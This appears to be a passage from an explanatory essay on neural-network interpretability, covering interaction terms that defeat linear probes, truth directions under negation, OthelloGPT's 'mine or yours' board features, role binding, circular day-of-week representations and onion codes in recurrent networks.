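The simplest explanation in the replies was that a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Two features may share some attention heads, and a head that attends to one word has less attention left for another. Neurons that respond to both features may already be close to saturation. If these small changes are systematic and don't all lie along the original directions, they add up to an interaction term that a probe can find. Marks preferred a similar explanation, in which a model has many features that are slightly correlated with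 the combination and a probe can add up their weak signals.

Other replies suggested that computing many combinations in advance might be useful, because an early layer has little information about which ones later layers will need. Shah also pointed out that a model needs an exclusive-or with "not" to work out the effect of a negation.

### How an interaction term misleads a probe

If a model makes exclusive-ors readable, a probe for one feature may fail when another feature changes, as in the earlier code with orthogonal average vectors and a large interaction term. How badly it fails depends on the strength of the interaction. Put the average of the four forms at zero and give the exclusive-or its own axis with strength s:

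| | number | tense | exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | −1 | −1 | −s |
| are | 1 | −1 | s |
| was | −1 | 1 | s |
| were | 1 | 1 | −s |

For a plural detector trained only on "is" and "are", the maximum-margin readout is (1, 0, s), with a cutoff at 0. Its readings in the two tenses are:

| s | reading for "are" | reading for "were" | past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | as good as present |
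| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | right, with a smaller margin |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | no better than chance |
| 1.5 | 3.25 | −1.25 | reversed |

The readings for "is" and "was" are the same numbers with opposite signs. In general, the reading for "were" is the reading for "are" times the parallelism score, (1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

Marks made this argument for s = 1 and was puzzled by the consequence. Every new dataset differs in some feature from the one a probe was trained on, so if all exclusive-ors were as prominent as the basic features, hardly any probe would work on new data. But many do, including a truth probe in Marks's own data that was trained on the "Alice:" statements and also worked on the "Bob:" statements.

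s is probably well below 1 in most cases. In LLaMA-2-13B, "not" and "Alice:" corresponded to the first and third most important directions of variation, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onward. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a small network in which training produces this difference. The network had 1,000 neurons and 100 on-off inputs, three of them active at a time. It learned to compute "A and B" for every pair of inputs at once, with every neuron contributing to every output. Linear readouts could recover both single inputs and exclusive-ors from the same neurons, but by Newgas's figures, the weights for an exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as long as those for a single input. Training that penalizes large weights will usually favor the single input.

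The exclusive-or results show limits to additivity but do not refute it. Plural and past can both be terms in the sum even if an interaction term remains, as it does when the plural shift varies between kinds of noun or when "hot dog" means a sausage. A probe's training data should therefore vary the features other than the one it detects, especially those likely to change later.

### True statements and the word "not"

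Negation is the best-studied case of this failure. Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this by measuring the interaction term. They used statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, with and without "not", and fitted the hidden states in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B with two vectors shared by all topics:

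| | true | false |
|---|---|---|
| without "not" | m₁ + g + p | m₁ − g − p |
| with "not" | m₂ + g − p | m₂ − g + p |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the two kinds of statement on a given topic. The vector g points from false to true in both rows, while p points from false to true in the first row and from true to false in the second. The same subtraction we used for "be" gives an interaction term of 4p.

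A probe trained only on statements without "not" learns a mixture of g and p, so it doesn't generalize to negated statements. On topics not used to fit the directions, readings along g were accurate for both kinds of statement, while readings along p were accurate for statements without "not" but almost always wrong for negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

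Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got true and false almost perfectly reversed on negated statements. In the middle layers, the probe began to work on both affirmative and negated statements.

| | variance along g | variance along p | implied parallelism score |
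|---|---|---|---|
| layer 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −0.58 |
| layer 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |

The first two columns show the share of truth-related variance that each vector explains. The last column can be calculated from them if g and p are at right angles. At layer 7, the interaction is stronger than the main effect, which corresponds to an s of almost 2 in the example above. At layer 12, the interaction is as large as it would be for four unrelated vectors. In later layers, g explains more of the variance and p explains less. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a transition at the layer Bürger's group chose, rather than a permanent feature of how models represent truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

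The vector p tracks whether the claim is true before any negation. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but the claim it negates is true. We could therefore describe the same four points with the features "the claim is true" and "the statement contains 'not'". In this description, p is an ordinary term of the sum and 4g is the interaction term. The code at layer 7 is closer to a sum under this description, while the later layers are closer to one under the original description. So a truth probe's failure in an early layer reflects the choice of feature as much as a failure of addition.

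### "Mine or yours" on the Othello board

The clearest case of a wrongly chosen feature comes from OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. The model's input doesn't include the board, but its creators found that a small neural network could recover the state of each square from the model's hidden states, while a linear probe couldn't. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

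In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels for each square from black, white or empty to "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. The table shows the best accuracy at any layer.

| probe | labels | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
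| nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. "Black" is therefore the exclusive-or of "mine" and "white to move". A linear probe can't recover this from an exact sum of the two, but a nonlinear probe can compute it. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is about what we would expect if it recognized empty squares and guessed the color of the rest, since roughly half the squares are empty on average during a game. If OthelloGPT represents whose turn it is, which seems likely, it is also an exception to Marks's finding, because a linear probe can't read this exclusive-or from its hidden states.

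Independent evidence supports redefining the feature after the failed test. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's representation of the board by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" on one square to the hidden state at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they changed nothing. A more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe gave an average of 0.12.

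Legal moves depend on many squares, so the low error rate suggests that changing one square left the others mostly intact, as we would expect from a sum. The Othello result therefore supports additivity, if we describe the board with the features the model uses. Lee and colleagues also conclude that whether a representation appears linear can depend on how researchers define the feature.

### Which noun is plural?

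A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Wattenberg and Viégas, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a scene whose vector is the sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector. A duck sitting on a capybara then has the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck.

The same problem affects grammatical number. "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", and "The key to the cabinets" needs "is". Suppose the three coordinates of a vector stand for "key", "cabinet" and plural. Adding the features of both nouns gives (1, 1, 1) for either phrase. The sum shows that one noun is plural but not which one, so no later layer could determine the right verb from it.

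One remedy is to transform each noun's vector in a way that depends on its role. If x is the vector for the subject and y the vector for the other noun, the combined vector is

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. In the simplest version, A puts the subject's features in the first three of six coordinates, and B puts the other noun's features in the last three:

| | subject | other noun |
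|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| The key to the cabinets | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

A readout of the third coordinate now gives the number of the subject, whatever the other noun is. (Whether exactly one noun is plural is still an exclusive-or, so a linear readout can't detect that.)

The roles can share coordinates. If A and B are random rotations in a space with thousands of dimensions, the vectors A·plural and B·plural are almost at right angles, and taking the dot product with A·plural gives the subject's number with a small error. Sharing coordinates increases interference, because features of both nouns are now active in the same vector. With 50 active features per noun and 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference rises from 0.11 to 0.16.

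Extra matrices can provide more "slots", and applying matrices repeatedly can represent nested phrases. In a tree, each parent's vector is M₁ times the vector of its first child plus M₂ times the vector of its second. The plural of a noun two levels down can then appear as M₁M₂·plural or M₂M₁·plural, depending on where the noun is, and these two vectors generally differ. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention layers do something similar to this binding, since each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrices. The match isn't exact, because a head's matrices keep only part of the vector, and different heads may not write in nearly orthogonal directions.

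There is some evidence that networks use codes like this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes can identify the subject, verb and object from a single vector for a sentence. The sentence vectors tested included a language model's last-layer hidden state at the final period. The paper also constructs such probes from a tensor product representation, which multiplies every coordinate of a word's vector by every coordinate of a vector for its role, then adds up the results for all the words. For a fixed role, this multiplication is again a matrix applied to the word's vector.

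A transformer can also avoid the problem because "keys" and "cabinet" have separate hidden states. An attention head that attends only to the subject passes on only the subject's number, so the two nouns never have to share a vector. Other mechanisms that Wattenberg and Viégas survey spread the relation over several positions. In BERT, for instance, the distances between word vectors reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. A model could also give words that belong together a shared tag, a direction in the hidden state with no meaning of its own. A search for interpretable features could easily miss such a tag.

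Role-specific matrices limit additivity in one respect. They give plural a different direction for each role, so there is no single plural vector for the whole phrase. But the directions for "plural subject" and "plural non-subject" still add.

This would complicate the search for features, because a sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably find two units for plural, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. They also describe a hypothetical layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's features to each hidden state. A probe for toxic text, trained on the hidden state of a harmless final word, would then detect Av, the transformed copy of the toxicity direction v. But the next word might depend more on v, so subtracting Av would have little effect, and good steering would need some combination of v and Av. They speculate that this could be another reason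 why the best vector for reading a feature is often a poor one for changing it.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. They argue that each circle is a single two-dimensional feature rather than two simpler ones. Two one-dimensional features would have to vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or never occur together. A circle's two coordinates are not independent, because the second must be zero when the first is at its maximum, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero for most days.

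The researchers found the circles by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity. A circle tends to produce a cluster of similar directions, because the sparsity penalty is lower with many units around the circle than with two units used for each day. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". Moving the hidden state along the circle changed the answer accordingly.

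The circles refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but a day's vector can still add to the rest of the hidden state. If plural adds the same vector to every day, then

x(Mondays) − x(Monday) − x(Fridays) + x(Friday) = 0

even though "Monday" and "Friday" are points on a circle. Engels and colleagues accordingly keep the sum in their revised hypothesis, which writes the hidden state as

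x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f is now a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day. Each matrix V places its feature in its own subspace, almost at right angles to the others. A date such as "a Monday in March" would be the sum of a point on the day circle and a point on the month circle. The circles are little evidence that hidden states are sums, because the autoencoder used to find them is built on that assumption. Measuring the interaction term above would be a better test.

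Linear readouts can still detect some sets of days on a circle. Neighboring days are about 51° apart, so the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the rest. A cutoff at 0.8 therefore detects only Tuesday. One readout can also detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbors. But no single linear readout can select just Monday and Thursday, because a straight line can cut off only an unbroken stretch of the circle.

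Addition fails for moving around the circle. The step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Thursday, and over all seven days these steps average to zero, so no single vector can represent "two days later". The model has to rotate the day's vector by about 103°, which requires a matrix or a nonlinear computation. The same is true of any feature that moves another feature around a circle.

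Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including a spiral that represents numbers in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B. A spiral takes up more dimensions than a circle, but the model can add it to the rest of the hidden state in the same way.

### Codes that use length

In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in gated recurrent units, networks that read one token at a time and keep everything in a single hidden state. Lee and colleagues describe the result as an "onion" representation, in which a token's position corresponds to a layer at a certain distance from the center rather than to a direction.

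An invented example shows why such a code resists linear readouts. Let token a be (1, 0) and token b be (0, 1), and let a network store a sequence of two tokens as 10 times the first plus the second:

| sequence | hidden state |
|---|---|
| a, a | (11, 0) |
| a, b | (10, 1) |
| b, a | (1, 10) |
| b, b | (0, 11) |

A readout of the first coordinate with a cutoff at 5 identifies the first token. But no linear readout can identify the second, because all four points lie on one line and the second token alternates a, b, a, b along it. To recover the second token, the network has to identify the first, subtract 10 times its vector, and read what remains.

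Whether this code is additive depends on the list of features. If the features are the token and its position, addition fails, because position multiplies the token's vector instead of adding to it. The interaction term, which is the difference between a and b in the first position minus their difference in the second, is 9 × (a − b). If the features are "a in first place", "a in second place" and so on, the hidden state is an exact sum. But "a in first place" and "a in second place" point in the same direction, as in the earlier case where past was exactly twice plural, so a linear readout cannot recover each feature from the sum.

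The circle for the days of the week can have its own subspace, separate from other features, but the layers of an onion share the same directions. Onion codes therefore undermine the main practical benefit of addition, even where the vectors technically add. It isn't clear how far this applies to language models. Lee and colleagues list the onion only for the recurrent network, and layer normalization in most transformers removes information carried by the hidden state's overall length. But it preserves the relative strengths of the hidden state's parts, so a transformer could in principle still store a sequence like the one in the table.
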